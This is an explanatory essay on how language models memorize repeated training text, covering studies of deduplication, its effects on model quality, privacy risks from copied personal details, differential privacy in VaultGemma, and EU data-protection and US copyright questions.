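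### Answers to ordinary prompts

Most of these tests try to draw out memorized text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead studied what models reproduce when given ordinary prompts. They used 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks, such as writing a tutorial, a film review or a short story. They tested models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 families, which were current in 2024.

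The developers had not disclosed their training data, so Aerni and colleagues compared the models' output with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted any stretch of at least 50 characters that appeared there word for word, excluding text copied from the prompt. Fifty characters is about nine words, a quarter to a third of the length of the usual 50-token minimum.

On average, such matches made up between 7 and 15 percent of a model's output. The Gemini models had the lowest rates, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest. More than 70,000 real conversations with older chatbots showed similar rates. Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000.

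Expository writing, which explains or informs, had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27 percent overlap, while half the stories written from Reddit prompts contained no match. An encyclopedia entry has a standard form and a limited set of facts to state, so you would expect some of this overlap even without memorization.

Some of the overlap is certainly stock phrasing. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the 50-character string "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people could have come up with. Other matches of similar length, including part of a GPT-4o sentence about the frequency of microwaves, appeared on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues found that matching strings were generally more predictable than other strings of the same length, but they did not estimate what share of the matches was stock phrasing.

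Their news prompts allow a rough estimate of how much overlap would occur without memorized coverage of the event. Articles about events from before a model's training cutoff overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events. A model can't have memorized coverage of an event that had not happened yet, so more than half the overlap in the first group would probably have occurred anyway. Most of that is presumably standard news wording, although some may be longer passages from older articles. The estimate may be too low, because the web collection ended in March 2022 and so had no coverage of the later events for the models to match by chance.

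However, models use common wording more than people do, which may be a result of training on so many copies of it. When people answered the same kinds of prompts, more than half of their texts had no 50-character match, whereas some models had a median overlap of up to 7.5 percent. The exception was film reviews, where people's average overlap exceeded 7 percent because of plagiarism. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

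The longest matches are harder to explain as stock phrasing. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Six of the nine models' longest matches contained code, although no prompt explicitly asked for it. Some of the code was boilerplate, but other examples had variable names and comments that a model would be unlikely to match by chance.

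The models also reproduced quotations from news interviews, such as a remark by the Spanish prime minister Mariano Rajoy, and sometimes misattributed them. Quotations are probably the most stable part of a wire story, because editors can shorten the report but have little freedom to reword what someone said.

Aerni and colleagues then instructed the models not to reproduce existing text. Average overlap for the Llama models fell from around 16 percent to around 6 percent, which means that much of the overlap was wording they could easily replace. Even with that instruction, models occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

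## Removing repeated text before training

If extra copies cause memorization, removing them before training should reduce it. Researchers have tested this by training the same kind of model on a corpus with and without the extra copies. Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting new text, which gives developers another reason to remove it.

### Models trained with and without copies

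Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model then generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. The table shows how much of each model's output was in 50-token passages that appear verbatim in the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
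|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass, each method had cut copying by at least 90 percent. The two models trained on deduplicated text copied more after the second pass, in which they saw every remaining passage again. Lee and colleagues trained only one model of this size on each corpus, so chance may explain the smaller differences in the table, but probably not a tenfold drop. Kandpal and colleagues, who counted 100-character strings, measured a twentyfold drop for deduplicated C4.

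The models copied far more when the prompt came from duplicated text. Given the first 32 tokens of a training page with near-duplicates, the model trained on the original data produced text very close to the true continuation over 40 percent of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied more from these prompts than from prompts with no duplicates. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that stricter deduplication may be necessary, though duplicated pages may also just be easier to predict.

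Carlini and colleagues ran their greedy test on the same models, grouping passages by their number of copies in the original C4. The original model reproduced 3.6 percent of the passages with fewer than 35 copies, and the model trained without repeated passages reproduced 1.2 percent of them. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication didn't help.

They suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies. This would matter most for boilerplate. If a search misses 2 percent of copies, a passage with 30 copies loses nearly all its repeats, but a passage with 10,000 copies still has 200.

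Deduplication cut unprompted copying tenfold but did not reduce memorization of the most repeated passages. This may be because a passage can pass the greedy test even if the model gives it a very low overall probability. Deduplication may lower that probability enough to keep the passage out of ordinary output, but not enough to make it fail the test.

Deduplication also reduced memorization only slightly in the Pythia models. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on the Pile with models trained on a deduplicated version in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original had memorized 1.62 percent of its training sequences, and the models trained on the deduplicated version memorized only slightly less. This is surprising because a memorized licence counts once for every copy in the original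 Pile, which should make deduplication look more effective than it is.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that the length of training offset some of the benefit of deduplication. Both sets of models trained on about the same number of sequences, but the deduplicated Pile was smaller, so the models trained on it went through it 1.5 times. They saw half of it twice, including half of any copies that deduplication had missed. This is probably only part of the explanation, because in Lee and colleagues' experiment a whole extra pass made models trained on deduplicated data copy only 22 to 40 percent more. Leftover copies and the use of a greedy test may matter more.

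Training a small model on a cleaned corpus can reveal that the cleaning failed, but a good result doesn't show that it worked, because a larger model may memorize passages that the small one didn't. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia 1.4B had memorized only 55 percent of the passages that Pythia 12B memorized, and the 70-million-parameter model only 20 percent. Over 90 percent of the passages that these small models had memorized were also memorized by the 12B model.

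### Effects on model quality

To check whether deduplication made their models worse, Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the test text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

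For the small, 110-million-parameter models, deduplication made little difference to perplexity on held-out C4 pages that had no duplicates. It raised perplexity on pages with duplicates in the training data, but this isn't a real loss, since the original model had trained on near-copies of those pages. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points, compared with a variation of about 1 point between the small models.

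Repeated text can also inflate test scores. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.58 on the rest.

In some cases repetition does much more damage than Lee and colleagues' results suggest. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on data in which 90 percent of the tokens came from text used once and 10 percent from a small set repeated many times. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when a set 0.1 percent the size of the training data was repeated about 100 times. It performed about as well on new text as a model half its size.

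Repeating a larger set a few times did much less damage, as did repeating a tiny set thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a set between these extremes is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough that memorizing it uses up much of the model's capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero.

Repeated training data especially harmed models' ability to copy from their prompts, which Hernandez and colleagues tested with a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When 3 percent of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, some models copied no better than models a third of their size trained without repetition. On general text, the same repetition hurt performance no more than a 15 percent reduction in model size would.

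These models all trained on 100 billion tokens regardless of size. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They expressed the damage as

$$\frac{C^*(L)}{C}$$

where $C$ is the compute used, $L$ is the average penalty the model reached on new text, and $C^*(L)$ is the compute that would reach the same penalty without repetition. For a 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token set, and the ratio fell to 0.67. The repetition had in effect wasted a third of the compute.

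The penalty rose by only a few percent, but lowering it even slightly takes a lot of compute. The exact ratio depends on a curve fitted to six training runs, so Chudnovsky and colleagues trust the general pattern of a peak at intermediate repeat counts more than the ratio.

The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for a 34-million-parameter model to 155 for the largest. Extending their formula to 8 billion parameters gives about 7, although they warn against using it for exact predictions about very large models. If the trend holds even roughly, a large enough amount of text with as few copies as a typical wire story could be harmful.

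In both experiments, every document in the repeated set had the same number of copies. In a web corpus, the number of copies varies, and most near-duplicate clusters in C4 are pairs. That may be why Lee and colleagues saw only modest gains from removing near-duplicates.

### Extracting the text of a page

Current pipelines remove much repeated text before they compare documents with each other. A crawler saves a page with its menus, footers and layout code, so the first step is to extract the readable text. *Olmo 3* describes this step for 252.6 billion web documents. Later filters deleted lines with stock phrases such as "items in cart" and "read more...", along with pages that were too short or too repetitive. These filters and a language filter left about 38.7 billion documents.

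Good extraction also makes copies easier to find. Suppose two outlets publish the same 400-word story, each with 100 words of its own menus and footers. Their Jaccard index is about 0.66, below the usual threshold of 0.8. Removing the menus and footers makes the pages identical.

Simple rules delete some useful text along with the boilerplate. *Olmo 3*'s filters, for example, remove lines with too many digits, which could include sports results or rows of a price table. Simple rules also leave some boilerplate behind. Many *Olmo 3* documents still contained headers and footers after near-duplicate removal.

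### Removing copies from repeated crawls

The next step is to remove exact copies, which takes little compute because the program only compares a hash of each document. *Olmo 3* did this within each snapshot of Common Crawl, which removed 24 percent of the pages, and then across all snapshots, which removed another 43 percent, so most of the exact copies came from different snapshots.

It isn't obvious that a developer should remove all repeated text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus whose makers deduplicated each snapshot separately, then tried four ways of removing repeats across snapshots.

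| What remained after deduplication across snapshots | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| One page per web address | 71.5% |
| One copy of each line | 77.8% |
| One copy of each line of at least 10 words, without pages left with fewer than three sentences | 85% |
| One copy of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% |

All four made the models worse, so the makers kept the separately deduplicated snapshots. One possible reason is that pages which stay online for years are better than average, and removing their copies reduces their weight in training. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that a high duplicate count is a weak sign of quality.

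But these experiments compared models' performance rather than how much they memorized. The 71.5 percent figure implies that the corpus contained about 3.5 times as much text as it would with one page per address, so some pages could still have enough copies to affect memorization.

*Primus* (2025) reports the opposite result for a small set of cybersecurity pages taken from FineWeb. Removing duplicates reduced the set from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. A model further trained on the deduplicated tokens did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on 0.23 billion tokens sampled from the original set. Both training sets were the same size, so the deduplicated one contained more distinct text. FineWeb's line-based rules also cut text out of the middle of pages, which may have caused separate harm.

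As with counting, searching a corpus in parts misses copies that fall in different parts. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes deduplicating Common Crawl in 100 parts, on the reasoning that large clusters such as licences would appear in every part and so be effectively removed. But if each part keeps one copy, up to 100 remain. For $C$ copies spread at random over $N$ parts, the expected number left is

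$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^C\right)$$

*Olmo 3* split its near-duplicate search into 32 parts. A page with 40,000 near-copies would be reduced to about 32, but a wire story with 30 would still have about 20. Deduplicating in parts therefore removes a much larger share of copies for mass-produced pages than for syndicated news.

RefinedWeb also kept a list of the URLs it had already used and removed those pages from later parts of the crawl. This doesn't help with syndicated stories, which appear at different URLs.

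### Choosing which near-copy to keep

After removing exact copies, a pipeline searches for near-duplicates and usually keeps one document from each cluster. *Olmo 3* kept the page with the latest crawl date. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes ranking documents by source and quality, then deleting the lower-ranked one in each matching pair.

When only one copy of a news story is kept, choosing the latest page makes corrections more likely to survive, while ranking copies by source could favour the news agency's own version. Either rule can delete original reporting. If a newspaper adds a 60-word local introduction to a 400-word agency story, keeping only the agency's version loses the introduction.

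The *Beam* pipeline accepts some false matches to run faster and find more duplicates. When pages share a template, removing even a correct match can lose information. For example, deleting the hotel page for Penmoor also deletes Penmoor's prices. Reading a sample from the largest clusters is a good way to spot such losses. *Olmo 3* also rechecked its clusters, comparing every pair in those with fewer than 500 documents and running a stricter MinHash on the rest.

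The choice between exact and near-duplicate removal matters even more for code. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) studied the effect of training on every saved version of a file rather than just the current one. In a random sample of 306 public projects, the typical history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Exact deduplication removed none of this repetition because each version was slightly different. Near-duplicate removal reduced it to about two copies.

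However, the widely used program that Chopra tested ignored dates when it chose which version to keep. It kept the current version of only 40 to 52 percent of files, so a model could learn from code whose bugs programmers had since fixed. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised the share to 94 percent and took almost no extra work.

Deduplication doesn't reliably remove a particular text completely, because it normally keeps one copy. Chopra found that the bug fixes used as answers in a popular coding test remained in a median of 18 later versions of the same file. Developers who want to exclude such text have to search for it separately.

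### Cutting repeated passages out of documents

Substring removal targets boilerplate repeated across otherwise different documents. *Olmo 3* looked for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. According to the main text, the procedure kept at least one occurrence of each string, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence. If every occurrence was removed, the full text of a repeated licence might never appear in the training data.

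Removing only exact matches can leave scraps of text between them. *Olmo 3* therefore removed a whole passage if it started and ended with repeated strings and those strings covered at least 80 percent of it. This leaves cleaner text, but it can also remove the only distinctive part of a passage, such as an author's name between two long standard notices.

Lee and colleagues warn that attribution text is often duplicated, so removing repeated passages may remove only the attribution from a document. A model could then learn a news story without the agency's credit, or a program without its licence. A developer can check for this by comparing documents before and after the cuts and looking for articles with no source, sentences that stop halfway, and missing quotations.

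*FLUX* (2026) describes removing whole paragraphs instead, which avoids broken sentences. The program reads through the corpus and, for each paragraph it keeps, records the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether an item has probably been recorded before. The program deletes a paragraph if more than 80 percent of its n-grams are already in the filter. If it deletes enough paragraphs from a document, it drops the whole document.

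A Bloom filter sometimes reports a new item as old, more often as it fills up, so *FLUX* monitors how full it is. The method can also delete a new paragraph built from common phrases, which may fail the 80 percent test because each phrase appeared in a different document. This makes the method good at removing stock language but risky for contracts and other formulaic writing.

### Repeating good sources on purpose

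After removing most of the repeats, developers often put some back. *Olmo 3* sorted its deduplicated web pages by topic and estimated quality, discarded the bottom 40 percent in each topic, and used the best pages up to seven times. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, this worked better than keeping only the top pages and repeating them all equally. *FineWeb2* chose which pages to repeat based on how many duplicates each had before deduplication. This helped even in languages where deduplication had brought little or no improvement.

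Repeating training text can help a model predict new text, but too many repeats can make its predictions worse. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 repeats of a fixed set of technical text for a 520-million-parameter model. Eight repeats gave the best predictions on new text of the same kind. Sixteen did clearly worse than eight in all twelve paired runs, even though it used twice as many training tokens.

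Using a page seven or eight times adds few copies compared with the copy counts of most boilerplate, but it also multiplies any boilerplate on the page. *Olmo 3* started with 137 billion tokens of code and used 409 billion in training, so it used each token about three times on average. At that rate, a licence notice left in 10,000 files would occur about 30,000 times in training. To predict memorization, developers should therefore count copies in the final training mixture, after all deliberate repetition.

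### Alternatives to removing copies

A developer can also cap the number of copies at more than one. In Wei and colleagues' insertion experiment, passages with four copies were hardly easier to tell from unseen text than passages with one. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier research in which about four passes through a whole corpus caused almost no loss of quality. A cap of around four might therefore give most of the protection of full deduplication while keeping some of the extra weight that duplication gives good pages. The cap would have to count near-copies, though, and larger models might need a lower one.

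Another approach keeps the copies but skips some tokens when computing the training penalty:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for the rest. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but it doesn't learn to predict them there. To reproduce the passage later, it has to guess them. If a 50-token passage has 12 skipped tokens and the model guesses each with a probability of 0.7, it gets all 12 right only about 1.4 percent of the time.

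The program must skip the same tokens in every copy, or the model will learn from one copy what it missed in another. It can decide whether to skip each token by hashing the few tokens before it. An edit to a wire story then affects only the choices for the tokens just after the edit. The method should work better for names and numbers than for stock text such as licences, where skipped words are easy to guess. Skipping tokens also reduces what the model learns from each pass.

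The developers of the code model StarCoder used a simpler version of this idea. Chopra reports that when a file changed by only a few lines between versions, they trained on the change and up to 32 lines around it in 80 percent of cases, rather than on the whole file, so that the model would spend less compute learning to copy unchanged code.

Developers can also try to confine memorization to parameters that they can switch off later. During training, each repeated document activates its own small set of extra parameters, which other documents leave mostly untouched. Developers hope the exact wording ends up there, while the shared parameters learn what is useful elsewhere. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text kept overwriting the memory of heavily copied passages in ordinary parameters, which gives some reason to expect this separation. But near-copies must activate the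 same set, so developers still have to find them, as they do for deduplication.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect a model, does little about text with many copies.

The remaining options leave the model as it is and restrict its use. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting the length of prompts, since longer prompts make extraction easier. Such a limit would make a chatbot much less useful for long documents, and a model could still complete a famous passage from just a few words.

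An output filter instead compares what the model writes with an index of its training data and blocks exact matches. Biderman and colleagues report that a filter by Ippolito and colleagues prevented all verbatim output, but that its designers acknowledged it was easy to get around. A model can still reveal a passage's content by changing the punctuation or a few words. A strict filter would also stop a programmer from getting the text of the MIT License, so the developer has to decide which memorized text to allow.

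## Judging the privacy risk

A developer deciding which memorized text to allow can ignore most boilerplate, but some repeated text contains names, phone numbers and home addresses. Personal details that appear many times in the training data are easier to extract, so deduplication should help protect privacy. However, many of these repeated details are already easy to find online, while the most sensitive information, such as a medical record, may appear only once.

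### How personal details get copied

Press releases usually end with a contact's name and phone number, and every site that prints the whole release prints those too. Someone who posts 300 messages to a public mailing list leaves 300 copies of their email signature, plus another for every reply that quotes it. Newspapers and notice sites republish court notices that name people in bankruptcy or the heirs to an estate. Directory sites copy listings from one another. When a news agency reports an arrest, the suspect's name goes out to every subscriber. If one outlet later corrects its story, the other copies stay unchanged.

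Deduplication works fairly well on press releases and agency reports because most of each document recurs, but it works badly on signatures and directory entries, which are often as easy to miss as one-line copyright statements.

A page with many near-copies may still contain personal details that occur only once. Zhang and colleagues found near-identical pages even in a deduplicated version of C4. The pages came from a site for former school pupils, which had generated one for each person someone searched for. Each example they print gives one person's full name six times and mentions a high school. As with the hotel pages, a model could memorize the template without learning where a particular person went to school.

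### Personal details in GPT-2's output

Of the 604 memorized GPT-2 passages, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details. Carlini and colleagues report that 16 of the 32 gave details for businesses and 16 for private individuals. They also recovered the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

Carlini and colleagues tested how much repetition within a single document is enough for memorization, using a page that listed the same web addresses many times. The largest GPT-2 model could produce every address that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the three they list with 17 or fewer occurrences. GPT-2 made about 12 passes over its training data, so 33 occurrences amounted to roughly 400 exposures. Deduplication that compares whole documents would not have removed any of the repeats within the page.

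GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web. The examples Carlini and colleagues describe were mostly harmless, such as error logs from a since-fixed server, but a model could preserve a deleted address in the same way. In another case, GPT-2 described a real 2013 murder but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. An error like this can do more harm than an accurate copy, and a check for long verbatim matches could easily miss it.

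Researchers later recovered personal information about dozens of people from ChatGPT, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

The usual 50-token test is poorly suited to personal details because a phone number or email address is much shorter. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model* (2025) describes a more direct test, which counts an email address as extracted if it appears in both the training data and the model's output. The researchers gave the models the same prompts before the extra training to check that the models had not already memorized the addresses.

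### What deduplication leaves behind

The large drop in copying described earlier is the argument for deduplication as a privacy measure, but that drop is an average over all kinds of text, most of it not personal. Deduplication does not remove a medical record that appears only once. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords and medical records, which they say should never be in training data.

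Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared C4 with its deduplicated version and found that removing near-duplicates mostly didn't affect the documents with the highest counterfactual memorization, which are those a model predicts much better if it has trained on them. This is partly because the removal deleted few documents, and partly because documents with near-copies tend to score low anyway.

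However, this result probably overstates the danger from a single copy. Zhang and colleagues trained each small model for 60 passes over its data, so even a unique document appeared 60 times, and the models began to overfit after about five passes. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone could extract the document. Kandpal and colleagues' models almost never produced strings unprompted if they occurred only once in the training data.

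Repeated details can pose a privacy risk even when they are already public. Lee and colleagues point out that a model could violate someone's expectations of privacy by revealing publicly available details in a surprising context. A name in a local court notice is public, but few people would come across it unless they were looking for it. A chatbot might mention the notice when asked about the person's work.

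Deduplication is a useful first step in reducing how often a model accidentally outputs widely copied details. It does little to protect rare details, which require filtering or a different training method.

### Differential privacy and copies

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training record. In the usual method, the training program caps the size of each record's contribution to an update and adds random noise to hide it. The resulting guarantee compares training with a record to training without it. If $p_0$ is the probability of some outcome without the record, such as the model's producing a certain phone number, and $p_1$ is the probability with it, then

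$$p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta$$

The developer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and smaller values give stronger protection. But the guarantee covers one record at a time. Adding $k$ copies one after another applies the inequality $k$ times, which gives

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$, the multiplier $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is about 7 for one copy and about $5 \times 10^8$ for ten. The table applies this multiplier, with $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, to a phone number that the model would otherwise produce once in ten billion tries.

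| Copies | Multiplier | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 403 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 485 million | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 26 billion | No limit |

These are upper limits rather than predictions, and a more detailed analysis of a particular training run might lower them. A model could train on 12 copies and still not memorize the number, but the general guarantee would no longer rule out memorization. Extra passes through the corpus don't cause the same problem, because the calculation of $\varepsilon$ already includes every use of a record in training.

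Differential privacy therefore protects rare details best and repeated ones worst, while deduplication does the opposite. Using both makes sense, because removing copies reduces $k$ and so restores some of the differential privacy guarantee.

### VaultGemma

The values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the table come from VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues describe training the model with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, an earlier Google model.

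Here a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Two identical sequences count as separate records. The developers also used some documents up to seven times, but those from most sources fewer than three times. A page that appears once on the web could therefore have only the protection the table shows for seven copies.

In *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee in terms of facts. The model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information. They add that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers know which data belongs to which user. On the open web, that would mean linking every page that mentions the same person, which is hard and raises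 its own privacy problems.

To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples from across the training data and prompted the model with 50 tokens of each. It never produced the next 50 tokens, even when they allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some of its training text.

A random sample is a weak test of repeated text, however, because most passages have few copies. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for the similarly sized Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

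Some of these completions may be good guesses, since Diwan and colleagues report no matched comparison with unseen text. They also can't confirm how often the passages occur in VaultGemma's own corpus. But the model completed the second half of one long, random-looking code, which is practically impossible to guess. The researchers also found details matching real people in two of 200 other outputs, though they say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization. These findings don't contradict the guarantee, but "no detectable memorization" is true only of the kind of sample Google tested.

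The protection also made the model much less capable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer design, but the large drop on trivia is consistent with the privacy guarantee. A training method that hides any fact found in only one sequence will hide obscure facts along with private ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop in longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent for factual accuracy, against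 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addresses whether a trained model can count as anonymous.

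The board says regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from it, or obtain the data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore require less resistance to attack from a model that only a company's employees can use than from one that anyone can download.

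This has to hold "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data was in the training set, so a low average rate of memorization is not enough. If a model had memorized three in every million of its training sequences, a test of a million random sequences would find none of them about 5 percent of the time. In a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, divided into sequences of VaultGemma's length, that rate would mean about 38,000 memorized sequences. Developers should therefore also test the passages most at risk, including personal details that appear many times in the corpus.

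The EDPB expects regulators to look at how a developer chose sources, filtered out personal data, trained the model and tested it. Its opinion names differential privacy as one relevant technique, but no single measure is decisive. The board also cautions that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. An output filter may stop a chatbot from revealing a number without making the number harder to extract from the model itself, which matters if the developer publishes the model.

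If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to it, but that doesn't make the model illegal. The developer still needs a legal basis for using the data. Companies often rely on legitimate interest, which requires them to show that they need the data and that people's rights don't outweigh the company's purpose.

More specific advice has followed, though much of it is still in draft. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for consultation in July 2026, suggest excluding websites that structurally contain certain kinds of data, filtering collected text by its syntax, and replacing or pseudonymizing personal data where feasible. Excluding a people-search directory could remove millions of listings, but it would not remove a phone number that appears across ordinary news sites. A syntax filter is more useful in that case.

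The EDPB also consulted until 30 October on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that, under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organization but personal for another, depending on the means each could reasonably use to identify people. A company that holds both a model and its training corpus might therefore be in a different position from a customer who has only the model.

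Britain's Information Commission set out expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, they broadly match the EU's but differ in documentation requirements and practical detail. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that cover leaks of training data, with adoption planned for November 2026, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026).

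### A phone number on 200 sites

Suppose a charity's press release ends with its spokesperson's name and mobile number, and 200 news sites carry the release. Editors often cut endings, so say that 120 sites keep the number.

It's unclear whether a model would memorize the text. 120 copies in a corpus of 13 trillion tokens are about as frequent as four or five copies in 500 billion. In the insertion experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens showed barely any memorization after four copies. But larger models memorize text after fewer copies, so the developer shouldn't rely on the size of the corpus to prevent memorization.

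Deduplication would help, but perhaps not enough. If the developer searched for near-duplicates within each of 32 parts of the corpus separately, about 31 copies would probably remain. With that many copies, differential privacy at VaultGemma's settings would give the phone number no guaranteed protection. Deleting phone numbers with a syntax filter is simpler because the filter works on each copy regardless of the surrounding text, though it would have to exempt emergency lines.

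The harm depends on whose number it is. If it were the charity's switchboard, a model that gave it out would help callers. But the spokesperson shared a personal number with journalists for one story, and a model might give it to anyone who asks about that person years later, when the number may belong to someone else. While the release is still online, the model adds little risk because a search engine reveals the number just as easily. The model adds more risk if the sites take the release down.

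The spokesperson's number is still personal data under the GDPR even though 200 sites have published it, but publication can affect what the spokesperson could reasonably expect. The developer should filter out the number and keep the rest of the release, since removing it makes almost no difference to the model's usefulness. After training, the developer can check whether the model gives the real number a higher probability than made-up numbers in the same format. If it does, some copies probably got past the filter.

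## Judging copyright claims

The charity in the last example wanted news sites to reprint its press release, but a news agency whose story appears on just as many sites may sue if a chatbot reproduces it for free. A copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant copied protected wording from a particular work. In the United States, the defendant can argue that the copying was fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

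When a model recites a memorized passage, the output is evidence that the developer copied the work, and it may also compete with the original.

### Copies on other sites

OpenAI accepts that models are more likely to recite text that is repeated in their training data. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a case brought by book authors, describes duplication as one of the most significant drivers of memorization. OpenAI explains that a model may encounter the same news excerpt "hundreds of times from different sources", and that the first stage of training does not distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage.

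This is a litigant's account, but it agrees with the insertion experiments. OpenAI can use it to present a recited article as an accident caused by the article's popularity, while a publisher can use it to argue that the company knew which texts were at risk. US copyright law doesn't require intent for infringement, so an accident is not a complete defence. OpenAI therefore also stresses its precautions. It says it has deduplicated its training data since at least 2019, trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and added an output filter. The filter covers only a subset of the training data, chosen by testing which passages the models were most likely to reproduce.

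Copies also make it harder to tell where a developer got a text. If 41 sites carry a story, including the publisher's own, a model that reproduces their shared wording could have learned it from any of them. Only details found in a single version, such as a rewritten opening, would help identify the source. This uncertainty seldom affects whether the developer copied the story, since copying it from a reprint is still copying it. It matters more when the publisher also claims that the developer bypassed a paywall or broke the site's terms.

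According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the domains of the publishers now suing it. A list of domains would presumably miss the same article on a syndication partner's site, in an archive or in a forum post. In the example, it would remove only one of the 41 copies. So even if a model recites an article, the developer may have applied its blocklist, and the blocklist alone doesn't prove that the model never trained on the article.

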